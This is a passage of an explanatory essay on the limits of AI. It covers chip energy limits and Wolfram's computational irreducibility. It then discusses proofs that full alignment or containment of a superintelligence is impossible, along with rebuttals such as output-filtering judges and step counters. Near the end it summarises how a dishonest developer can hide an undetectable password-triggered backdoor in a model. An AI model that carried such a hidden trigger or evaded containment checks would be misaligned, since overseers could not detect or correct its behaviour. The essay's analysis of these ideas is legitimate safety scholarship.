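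He then argues that the remaining improvements are nearly used up. In his view, the performance of AI chips (GPUs) for their price peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory and less precise numbers. The latest reduction in precision was from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that this made training a large model 1.9 times faster and tripled peak speed in use, with about 1 per cent lower accuracy on most tests. Engineers can't halve the number of bits many more times.

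The essay's other main premise is that "linear progress needs exponential resources", meaning that each equal step in an AI's performance takes several times more computation than the last. According to Dettmers, better GPUs used to supply that growth at roughly constant cost, and without them the cost will multiply. He concluded that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left, and that better ways of connecting chips within a rack (a cabinet of machines) would run out in 2026 or 2027. He argued that even a superintelligence could not improve hardware that was already close to its limits.

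### Replies and results so far

Dan Fu of the AI company Together AI published a reply a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu pointed out that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that running finished models often uses less than 10 per cent. He also argued that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effects of the newest chips. Full use of the chips would give a fivefold gain in training and a more than tenfold gain in running models, but part of the waste may be unavoidable because chips often sit idle while waiting for data. Dettmers and Fu appeared together in January on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed the movement of data and Fu stressed the unused performance.

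In *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen*, the reader Dirk Bruere (2025) objected that the essay ignores analog hardware such as memristors. These electronic components can store a number and compute with it in the same place, which would avoid much of the data movement. However, an argument about the limits of GPUs does not have to cover them.

As of early December 2026, none of the essay's deadlines has passed. The one-year deadline falls on 10 December 2026, and the two-year deadline a year later. The forecast for racks runs to the end of 2027. But this year's results count against the essay's suggestion that AI progress might be reaching a plateau. Dettmers called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive, and within a year AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. This doesn't settle his claim about scaling, because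 nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better methods. His claim that AGI will never happen has no deadline, and he now defines AGI to include physical work, so no mathematical proof could refute it.

The evidence on chips is mixed. In June 2026 IBM presented a chip technology that is almost twice as dense as the one it announced in 2021 and up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient, as Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*. It could reach the market within about five years. The efficiency gain is meaningful, but spread over the five years between the announcements, it is only about 11 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the best AI chips had been improving almost four times as fast. If future gains came from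 smaller transistors alone, they would be much slower than AI companies are used to, as Dettmers expects.

He doesn't dismiss AI in general. A month after the essay, he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text, and said that a model had written over 95 per cent of the essay itself from his dictation.

### How far conventional chips can go

Ho and colleagues, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, tried to calculate the limit instead of inferring it from trends. Their study covers CMOS, the technology in practically all processors, and adds up the energy of switching transistors and charging wires for one operation:

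E = Q × N_T + C × L × N × V².

Q is the energy lost per switch, and N_T is the number of switches per operation. N is the number of wires the operation charges, L their average length, C their capacitance per unit of length and V the voltage. Of these terms, Landauer's bound limits only Q. A transistor needs a margin above the bound to work reliably, so the estimate uses values of Q between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, roughly 10 to 350 times the bound at room temperature.

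The other values come from engineering. A simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during an operation, so N_T is at least 30. Control circuits could raise it to 3,000. The ranges for the wires are similarly wide. Drawing values at random from all these ranges many times gave a typical limit of about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. If 16-bit operations take sixteen times as much energy, their limit is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The plausible range is 50 to 1,000 times.

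Much of this headroom comes from cutting overhead. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can perform per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. A talk at Sandia National Laboratories (2023) put conventional chips only about ten times from their limit, but that figure covered only "low-level" efficiency, meaning the devices a chip is made of. It left out what designers could save by arranging those devices better, which may partly explain why it is so small.

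At 40 per cent a year, a 200-fold improvement takes nearly 16 years, and the plausible range gives 12 to 21 years. Conventional chips could therefore reach their limit in the 2030s or early 2040s, or much later if progress slows. Chips at the estimated limit, using as much energy as the world used in 2021, could perform about 10³⁵ operations in a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that this is ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. One per cent of that energy would still allow a hundred million times the computation used to train GPT-4.

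### Headroom beyond conventional chips

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used this result in its wider estimate of how far AI could progress. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better software as extra computation.

| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 (originally 13) | AI could learn far more efficiently than the brain |
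| Conventional chips | about 2 | The 200-fold estimate for CMOS |
| Chips near Landauer's bound, including those 2 | about 6 | Ten erasures per operation |
| More chips, powered on Earth | about 5 | Solar power on a vast scale |

The third figure requires converting erasures into operations. At room temperature, Landauer's bound allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Like Carlsmith, Forethought counts at least eight erasures for an operation on 8-bit numbers, and rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ for current chips, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude.

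The number of erasures per joule comes from well-established physics, but the number per operation is a guess about circuits. If each multiplication erases 512 bits, as in the efficient digital multipliers that Carlsmith described, the gap shrinks to 4.8 orders of magnitude. The calculation also leaves out the energy for moving data, which Dettmers considers the main problem. However, reversible computing could widen the gap beyond 6.5 orders of magnitude.

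The software figure is much less certain. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, based on Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ a second over 30 years. A hypothetical future model trained with 10²⁹ operations would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, if each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's. The original version, from February 2025, added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for ways to improve on human learning, such as better data and more time spent studying, for a total of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13. A revised version lowered the top of the range to 15 and the midpoint to 12. The calculation uses no law of physics, and any error in Carlsmith's estimate would carry directly into the result.

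The figure for building more chips starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which Forethought estimated at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Forethought thought this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then raise the total energy supply about 3,000 times. The amount of sunlight is well known, but physics does not determine whether anyone would build so many solar panels.

Forethought calls this a rough research note and warns that progress could slow long before it reaches any physical limit. Even so, the estimates change what Dettmers's rule about exponential resources implies. If each equal step of progress takes ten times the resources of the one before, every order of magnitude of headroom allows one more step. Conventional chips would then allow about two more steps, and better software might allow a dozen.

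### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Ho and colleagues explicitly excluded reversible chips from their limit, and Stiefel and Coggan doubted that such chips could be fast enough. Until recently there was little hardware to test either position. In August 2025, the London company Vaire Computing tested a reversible chip called Ice River. It used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

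Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers and 1.77 for a simpler array of capacitors. A factor above 1 means a net saving. If the factor is the energy used without recovery divided by the energy used with it, 1.41 means a saving of 29 per cent, which fits the other report. Conventional AI chips have been reducing the energy needed for the same work by about that much every year.

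Ice River was not an attempt to beat them, though. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*) that the company had put most of its effort into the part that recycles energy and kept the logic simple. Vaire wants its second chip to compete on speed, power use and size. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's hardware as proof of concept. Vaire's own profile, AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing*, describes a path to production chips this decade.

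The larger savings would come from running slowly, as with Bennett's chemical computer. Earley told the science publication FirstPrinciples that halving a reversible chip's clock speed cuts its energy use by a factor of four, so two such chips do the work of one at full speed on half the power. This suits AI, because many chips can work on parts of the same computation at once. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that cooler chips can also sit closer together, so data travels a shorter distance.

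But if the rule holds, cutting the power tenfold takes ten times as many chips. Ho and colleagues note that energy is only a small part of the cost of computation, so most buyers would lose money by doing this. The trade makes more sense for a company that has money for chips but can't get a larger grid connection.

Superconductors offer another way to save energy. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. It works at −269°C, where even a perfect refrigerator would raise the total energy use about seventyfold. This removes much of its claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. The device is also only a single bit, not a working computer.

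### Slower is not the same as impossible

Energy does hold AI back. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, and that AI facilities will account for about three quarters of the increase. It listed delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment among the limits on growth. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the grids there can support, and companies will not build all of them.

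Suppose that some future AI needs 100 times as much computation per year as a company can now supply. If the company's power supply doubles in five years, it grows by about 15 per cent a year. If its chips also become 40 per cent more efficient each year, the company can supply enough computation in just under ten years. If its power supply never grows again, the company needs nearly fourteen. If better software also halves the computation required each year, the company needs about four years with growing power and four and a half without it. Freezing the power supply therefore causes a delay of between six months and four years, depending on the software, but the company still reaches the same capability.

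To prove that superintelligence will never come, an argument from physical limits has to show that the least computation it needs is more than anyone will ever be able to supply. Stiefel and Coggan based their estimate of that minimum on a brain simulation, which shows only that one method needs a great deal of computation. Dettmers comes closer to a complete argument, because he claims that software, like chips, is running out of room to improve. He calls the transformer, the design behind today's language models, "close to physically optimal", but gives no calculation of the optimum. His essay also contains evidence against this claim. He argues that the leading labs' huge data centres may lose their value because the small Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai reached the frontier without many resources. If they did, better methods can still make up for a shortage of hardware.

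## Computational irreducibility and the claim that AI cannot be predicted or aligned

Some arguments about AI concern how much anyone can know about a computation before it happens, rather than how much computing the available energy and chips allow. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its outcome is to run it step by step. He concludes that AI will never be able to solve all of science, and that nobody can guarantee that an advanced AI will behave well. Others have gone further and claimed to prove that full alignment, meaning AI that reliably acts in line with human values, is impossible. Irreducibility is a mathematical idea, not a law of physics, but Wolfram applies it to the physical world because he thinks of everything in nature as a computation.

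### Running a cellular automaton

Wolfram's favourite examples are elementary cellular automata. Each one is a row of cells that are either black (1) or white (0). At every step, each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

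Under rule 30, the combinations 100, 011, 010 and 001 make the middle cell black, and the other four make it white. A single black cell then develops like this:

```
step 0       1
step 1      111
step 2     11001
step 3    1101111
step 4   110010001
step 5  11011110111
```

The middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and continues without any visible pattern. The obvious way to find its colour after a billion steps is to compute every row up to that point, which takes on the order of 10¹⁸ cell updates. A lookup table that advances several cells by several steps at once reduces the work only by a constant factor, so a method must save more than that to count as faster.

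Rule 90, which makes a cell black when exactly one of its neighbours is black, also produces an intricate pattern from a single black cell. But there is a formula for this pattern, and finding the colour of any cell after a billion steps only requires comparing about thirty pairs of binary digits. So a process that looks complicated isn't necessarily irreducible.

Rule 30 has some predictable features too. The neighborhoods 001 and 100 both give black, so the cells at both ends of the pattern are always black, and after n steps the pattern is 2n + 1 cells wide. Wolfram calls such features "pockets of computational reducibility" and says that every irreducible system has infinitely many of them.

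Mathematicians have proved that some automata have no general shortcut. Matthew Cook showed that rule 110 can carry out any computation when its starting row encodes the program. A method that always jumped far ahead in rule 110 would therefore do the same for every long computation, which a 1965 theorem proves is impossible. There is evidence that rule 30 has no shortcut either, but no proof. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for a proof that finding the nth cell of the middle column takes at least about n steps. At the time, nobody had even proved that the column never starts to repeat.

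Stephen Wolfram's broader claim, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is a conjecture that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple, including brains, computers and the weather, can perform equally sophisticated computations. If it is true, no brain or AI can systematically predict what other such systems will do faster than they do it. The conjecture is hard to test because "obviously simple" has no exact definition.

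### Wolfram's conclusions about AI

Wolfram (2024) answers the title question of *Can AI Solve Science?* with "inevitably and firmly no". He argues that to predict everything a system will do, an AI would have to compute the outcome in fewer steps than the system itself takes, and irreducibility prevents this. He also trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide. The network received the top half of each pattern and had to continue it. It got the simple regions right but was only "vaguely right" in the complicated ones, and it improved slowly with more training.

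The network had to predict the pattern without running the rule. As Wolfram noted, an AI that can run the rule can predict everything, but it has to do all the work. The same limit applies to human scientists, who have made a lot of progress without solving everything. So the limit rules out a complete science, but implies nothing about how far AI can go compared with people.

Wolfram also made a forecast that doesn't follow from irreducibility. He expected AI to be useful where an "80%" answer is good enough and to fail where the work has to be exact. He was judging the AI of 2024 working on its own. He recommended combining AI with formal methods, which can supply the exactness, and warned that better engineering might change his conclusions.

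Wolfram made his argument about safety in an earlier essay, *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023). He imagines someone who wants to set up an AI that will "never do anything bad". If the AI's behaviour is irreducible, no set of rules can guarantee this, because nobody can work out all the consequences of the rules. Testing can't guarantee it either, since the AI may meet a situation that nobody tested, such as an earthquake unlike any before it. The only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make the system reducible, but then it "can't make use of the full power of computation". He accepts that there is also no proof that people in charge won't do anything crazy.

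By Stephen Wolfram's own account, this argument hardly applied to the AI of 2023. In most neural networks, data passes through the layers once, and he considered such a computation too shallow to be irreducible. ChatGPT takes its own output as input, which might in principle allow any computation, but he thought that in practice it did almost no deep computation. The argument applies better to AI agents that write and run programs.

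Wolfram has also said that there can be no mathematical definition of alignment. In an interview excerpted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, Joe Walker suggested that irreducibility must make such a definition impossible. Wolfram agreed, but he gave mostly other reasons: people don't want AI to behave as people do, they disagree about what to aspire to, and ethical questions can't be studied in isolation because each one involves so much else. These reasons would hold even if every computer program were perfectly predictable. He suggested drawing up a couple of hundred possible principles, such as "An AI must always have an owner", and letting people choose among them. One reader pointed out that he had just dismissed the idea that a list of principles could be enough.

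### A claimed proof that full alignment is impossible

Hector Zenil of King's College London and three co-authors make a stronger claim. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, argue that misalignment is inevitable. They start from these premises:

- An AI with human-level general intelligence must be computationally universal, meaning that it can run any program. Simpler systems are predictable but not capable enough.
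- By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any sufficiently expressive formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. They take this to mean that nobody can fully predict or control a universal AI from outside.
- Any system that supervises the AI has the same weakness, so adding more layers of control doesn't help.

The proof uses the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, for example running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop. The procedure would therefore be wrong about that program.

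Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues imagine an AI agent that simulates another program. The agent's outputs settle to a constant value if that program stops and keep changing if it never does. A procedure that could tell, for every such agent, whether its outputs will settle would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. They then extend the result to "any LLM AI agent", meaning any agent built on a large language model, and conclude that steering AI behaviour is impossible too.

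This conclusion doesn't follow, even if we grant the extension to all agents. Whether an agent's outputs settle down or keep changing doesn't determine whether the agent is harmful, so the proof is not about alignment. Being unable to check a system doesn't make it misaligned either. A program that answers every request with "I can't help with that" is useless, but it is hard to see why it would inevitably be misaligned.

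### Competing systems as a remedy

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues consider full alignment impossible, so they propose making use of misalignment. Under their approach, which they call "agentic neurodivergence", developers would deliberately build AI systems with different objectives, such as maximising overall welfare, following moral rules or seeking the truth. The systems would compete and cooperate without a central coordinator, because a coordinator would be another agent that nobody can control. People could side with whichever systems were most aligned with human interests, and no single system would come to dominate. The researchers expect the impossibility of alignment to help, because it should also prevent the AI systems from all aligning with each other.

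The published version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), reports experiments in which language models debated ten ethical questions. One was how to stop the exploitation of nature, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". Others concerned euthanasia, free speech and a universal basic income. Two groups debated each question. In the group of "proprietary" models, which included ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA, a human expert tried to provoke the others. In the group of open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama had instructions to do the same. A debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes. The debates produced 1,029 comments.

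The researchers grouped the comments by meaning. According to the 2025 version, the proprietary models peaked at 5 clusters of ideas, while the open models reached more than 12. They also scored how stable each participant's opinion was, weighting meaning at 40 per cent, the complexity of the text at 30 per cent and its emotional tone at 30 per cent. Sharp drops in this score were rare among the proprietary models but frequent among the open ones.

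These results don't test the impossibility proof, since every debate was short and ended. They are also weak evidence for the remedy. The open group had two provocateurs and the proprietary group had one, which likely explains some of the difference, according to the 2025 version. A model's stability score can also fall when its tone changes but its view doesn't. Most importantly, a wider range of opinions in a debate is not the same as safety. The two open provocateurs made more of the comments that the researchers classed as harmful to humans or very risky.

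The theoretical case for diversity is that the probability of all the systems turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of five systems independently has a 10 per cent chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. So the proposal depends on whether the other systems can stop a harmful one, and on whether the systems are independent. Models trained on similar data may well share the same faults, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suspect shared biases in the training data of the models they tested.

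### Every possible program and the one somebody built

The halting problem had entered the debate about AI safety before. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, argued that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program will harm people. Someone could then take an arbitrary program X and write a new one that runs X first and does something harmful afterwards. The new program causes harm only if X stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem. (This assumes that X does no harm itself.)

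The Max Planck Society publicized the theorem under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes further than the theorem does. The text under the headline makes the much narrower claim that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would cause harm.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the theorem concerns a procedure that works for every possible program, while engineers need to know only about the program they are building. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers have proved that certain operating systems meet their specifications.

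The same distinction undermines the step from some agents to "any LLM AI agent". Whether one particular agent's outputs settle down on a fixed input has a definite answer. Either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives that answer, so a single case cannot be undecidable in Turing's sense. The difficulty is finding out which one is correct. For some specially constructed programs, the answer cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, but nobody has shown that useful AI systems are like this.

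Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They assumed that a superintelligence would contain a program able to run every other program, so that certifying it would mean certifying them all. CSER replied that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. This would be a serious restriction today, since AI agents routinely write and run code. CSER's other reply is better. A system that can run any program will not necessarily run all of them. A person with pencil and paper, for example, can carry out any program step by step, but people choose what to calculate for reasons, which makes them partly predictable.

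Even some researchers who doubt that AI can be controlled accept that these proofs are limited. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, notes that the containment proof works "only for arbitrary programs". *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such theorems by Brcic and Yampolskiy, concludes that results of this type rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. It lists the uncontrollability of AI itself as shown only "under degenerate conditions" and without full rigour.

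### An unpredictable program that stays within bounds

Wolfram's argument is about particular systems, so distinguishing one program from all programs doesn't answer it. Rule 30 is a single program, and if he is right, nobody can find the billionth cell of its middle column without an enormous amount of computation. But guaranteeing that a system is safe rarely requires knowing every step it will take.

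Suppose a program controls a heater, whose setting x starts at 50. At each step, the program reads the next cell in the middle column of rule 30. It adds 10 to the setting if the cell is black and subtracts 10 if it is white. It then applies a limit:

x = min(70, max(30, x ± 10)).

The first six cells are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, so the setting goes from 50 to 60, 70, 60, 70, 70 and 70. Without the limit, the last two steps would have raised the setting to 80 and then 90. If rule 30 is irreducible, there is probably no quick way to find the setting after a billion steps.

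We can still easily prove that the setting will never leave the range from 30 to 70. It starts inside the range, and the last operation of every step puts it back inside if necessary. The proof uses only these two facts, so it holds however complicated the rest of the program is, and would hold even if the cells came from coin flips, a superintelligence or an enemy.

The heater program shows that a system can keep the full power of computation and still have guaranteed properties. The only restriction is that it can't choose settings outside the range. Wolfram accepts that people can be sure of some reducible features, and staying between 30 and 70 is one of them. The important question is whether engineers can make the features they care about provable, and irreducibility alone doesn't determine that.

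A heater's safe range is easy to state, but nobody knows how to write the corresponding formula for an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company. Guaranteeing the output also doesn't guarantee its effects, since 70 may be too hot for someone who is ill. These problems are serious, but they come from the difficulty of saying what people want and of modelling the world.

### Programs that have to stop

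Undecidability also depends on letting a program run for ever. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Melo, Máximo and colleagues build on this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They accept that no procedure can check every possible AI, and argue that developers should therefore build systems that are certain to stop.

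A neural network that passes data through a fixed number of layers always stops. If its input is L bits long, a computer could in principle determine whether the network is aligned by running it on all 2^L possible inputs and judging each output. An agent that runs the network in a loop may never stop, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

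They also describe a filter that avoids checking every input. Another program, the judge, examines each output before anyone sees it and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system's outputs always pass the judge's test, for the same reason that the heater always stays within its range.

Checking every input is usually infeasible. A prompt of only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of plain text, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, far more than an Earth-sized computer could try under Bremermann's limit. Melo and colleagues recognise this and suggest that a checkable system should have about 2⁸⁰ cases. They also stress that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned, and that the hardest part of the filter is writing a judge that captures human values.

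Strictly speaking, the halting problem doesn't apply to any real computer. Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, while a machine with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states and must eventually stop or repeat itself. Even a small memory has far too many states to examine, so the obstacle for a real machine is the amount of work. Engineers can often reduce that work by designing the system to be easier to check.

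### Predictable on a larger scale

A reader of Wolfram's essay on science objected that an intelligent agent would look for a simpler description of an automaton rather than try to predict every cell. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature instead of tracking each molecule. This is called coarse-graining, and the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld had tested it on cellular automata in 2004.

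They divided the row into blocks of two, three or four cells and labelled each block black or white according to a fixed recipe. They then looked for a new rule that would predict the labels without using the individual cells. They found such a coarse-grained rule for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rule 110, for which some long-run questions are undecidable. They found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. Larger blocks might have worked for these, but the search quickly became too demanding.

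Rule 146, which produces random-looking patterns from a random start, shows how this can work. A cell turns black if all three cells are black, or if one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. Checking the combinations shows that three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, which can only come from seven, and those from nine. Suppose the row is divided into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only if all its cells are black. After three steps, a block is black exactly when it and both its neighbours were black at the start. This is rule 128, one of the simplest rules. So solid black stretches of three or more cells shrink steadily and never form again.

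The forecast is exact, but it covers only long black stretches, which are rare in a random row. Israeli and Goldenfeld proved that an irreducible system can have predictable large-scale behaviour, but they did not prove that the predictable part will be the part someone needs to know. No theorem establishes whether "harmful" is one of the predictable categories for an AI.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, study what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Among models that run within a time limit, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and the details it fails to predict. The information in that model, which they call epiplexity, is the structure the observer can learn. The remaining details are random to that observer.

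A rough way to measure epiplexity is to train a neural network on the data and plot its prediction error during training. The level at which the error stops falling reflects the randomness, and the area between the curve and that level reflects the structure. If the data comes from a good pseudorandom number generator, the network learns nothing, so the error stays at one bit per binary digit and the area is zero. If the data is a string of zeros, the error drops to zero almost immediately, so the area is tiny. Patterns that take a long time to learn produce a large area.

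Finzi and colleagues use the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton with very simple rules, as one example. Small groups of cells called gliders form in it and move diagonally by one cell every four steps. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell and would not need to know about gliders. A limited observer does better by learning which objects form and how they behave. It can then predict that a glider with nothing in its way will move a million cells in four million steps, without simulating any of those steps. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable, but this doesn't affect the prediction about the glider. According to Finzi and colleagues, a limited observer's model can contain more structure than the rules that generated the data.

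Something similar happens in chaotic systems, where small errors grow until exact prediction fails. An observer may be unable to predict such a system's state far ahead but still learn how often each kind of state occurs.

### What only a run can reveal

A theorem rules out any general procedure for certifying every AI system that anyone might build. Some behaviour has no practical shortcut, so people can discover it only by running the system. Wolfram's warning about surprises is sound in those cases.

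Sometimes even running a system doesn't reveal how it can misbehave. A program can store the scrambled form of a password and behave well until someone types the password itself. This is a single program that runs quickly, and the only question is whether any input makes it misbehave. Yet if the scrambling is good, an inspector who doesn't know the password has no practical way to find that input. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide this type of backdoor in certain machine-learning models so well that no efficient test can detect it. Results like this are more worrying than the halting problem because they apply to systems of realistic size that always stop. But they depend on someone having hidden the trigger, which an honest developer can prevent by controlling how the system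 is built.

Testing can still provide evidence when proof is out of reach. If a model handles a million randomly chosen conversations without a serious failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about three in a million. Irreducibility doesn't weaken this calculation, which uses no knowledge of how the model works. The calculation does require later conversations to resemble the tested ones, and a failure rate of three in a million may be too high. A model that fails once in ten million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of passing such a test, and would fail around a hundred times in its first billion conversations.

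## Chaos and how far any intelligence can see ahead

Computational irreducibility makes some outcomes slow to compute even when the starting point is known exactly. Chaos adds another problem, because nobody knows the starting point of a physical system exactly, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. A faster computer can't supply the unmeasured details. Some writers have concluded that even a superintelligence could see only a little further ahead than people can, and would therefore be much less powerful than many expect.

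### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecast starts with an error ε₀, and the error grows at a constant rate λ. After time t the error is

ε(t) = ε₀e^(λt).

The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting ε(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀).

Better measurements make ε₀ smaller, but ε₀ appears only inside the logarithm. If errors double every two days, measurements a million (about 2²⁰) times more accurate delay the forecast's failure by about 20 doublings, or 40 days. Another 40 days would require another millionfold improvement.

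*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (Guinn, 2020) gives an example that anyone can try on a computer. A number x starts at 0.5, and each second its new value is the square of the old one minus 1.9. The value jumps around without settling into a pattern. If x is a position in metres and the first measurement is wrong by 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends this to 74 seconds.

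The real atmosphere may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in features 500 kilometres across take five days to spoil the forecast of features twice that size, and that each halving of the scale halves the time. Starting with errors at ever smaller scales then gives a horizon of 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … days, which never reaches ten. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement therefore adds fewer days than the last, whereas under steady doubling each would add the same number.

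### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) applies the same reasoning to a game in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, a page for the research group AI Impacts. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 centimetres between them. The table is flat and frictionless, the ball bounces perfectly, and the player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

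Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces directions that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap, they are at least

(2L/R) × d = 5d

apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one at all.

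Heninger assumes that the player knows the ball's velocity exactly and that the disks are perfect. Both assumptions make prediction easier, so dropping them would only strengthen the result. The weak step is the claim that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids knowing the ball's position to better than an atom's width. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle allows an error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller, so prediction would fail after about 22 bounces rather than 12. The atoms of a real table jostle and leave its surfaces uneven, so 12 may still be a fair figure in practice. The mistake hardly affects the conclusion, because the number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the precision. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows about three bounces to be predicted, so better measurement would help somewhat, but no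 intelligence will predict the hundredth bounce.

Heninger then concludes that skill has a ceiling, because nobody can plan around events they can't predict. But Heninger also explains on the same page how professionals get high scores. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely goes near the chaotic part of the table. The calculation doesn't limit how long they can keep this up. The best strategy would be the same whether prediction failed after 3 bounces or 300.

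*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes the general argument that there is a low limit on how well a superintelligence could predict chaotic systems, even with unlimited computing power, if it still has to obey the laws of physics. The paper acknowledges that a system's statistics are often predictable even when its exact course isn't, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. Its main example is the weather, for which it says simulations become useless after about ten days.

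### What AI has done for weather forecasts

Traditional weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI models use about forty years of past weather to learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures, for forecasts from a few days to two weeks ahead. They do less well on extremes unlike anything in their training data. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained AI model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based one.

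This success refuted an earlier argument that weather can't be forecast from data alone. By one estimate, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite, doing so would take 10³⁰ years of weather records. That estimate was for a forecaster who finds a past day almost identical to today and copies what happened next. Neural networks learn general patterns instead, so they don't need a near-perfect match. As with Bremermann's limit and exhaustive search, the calculation was correct for one method but had little bearing on others.

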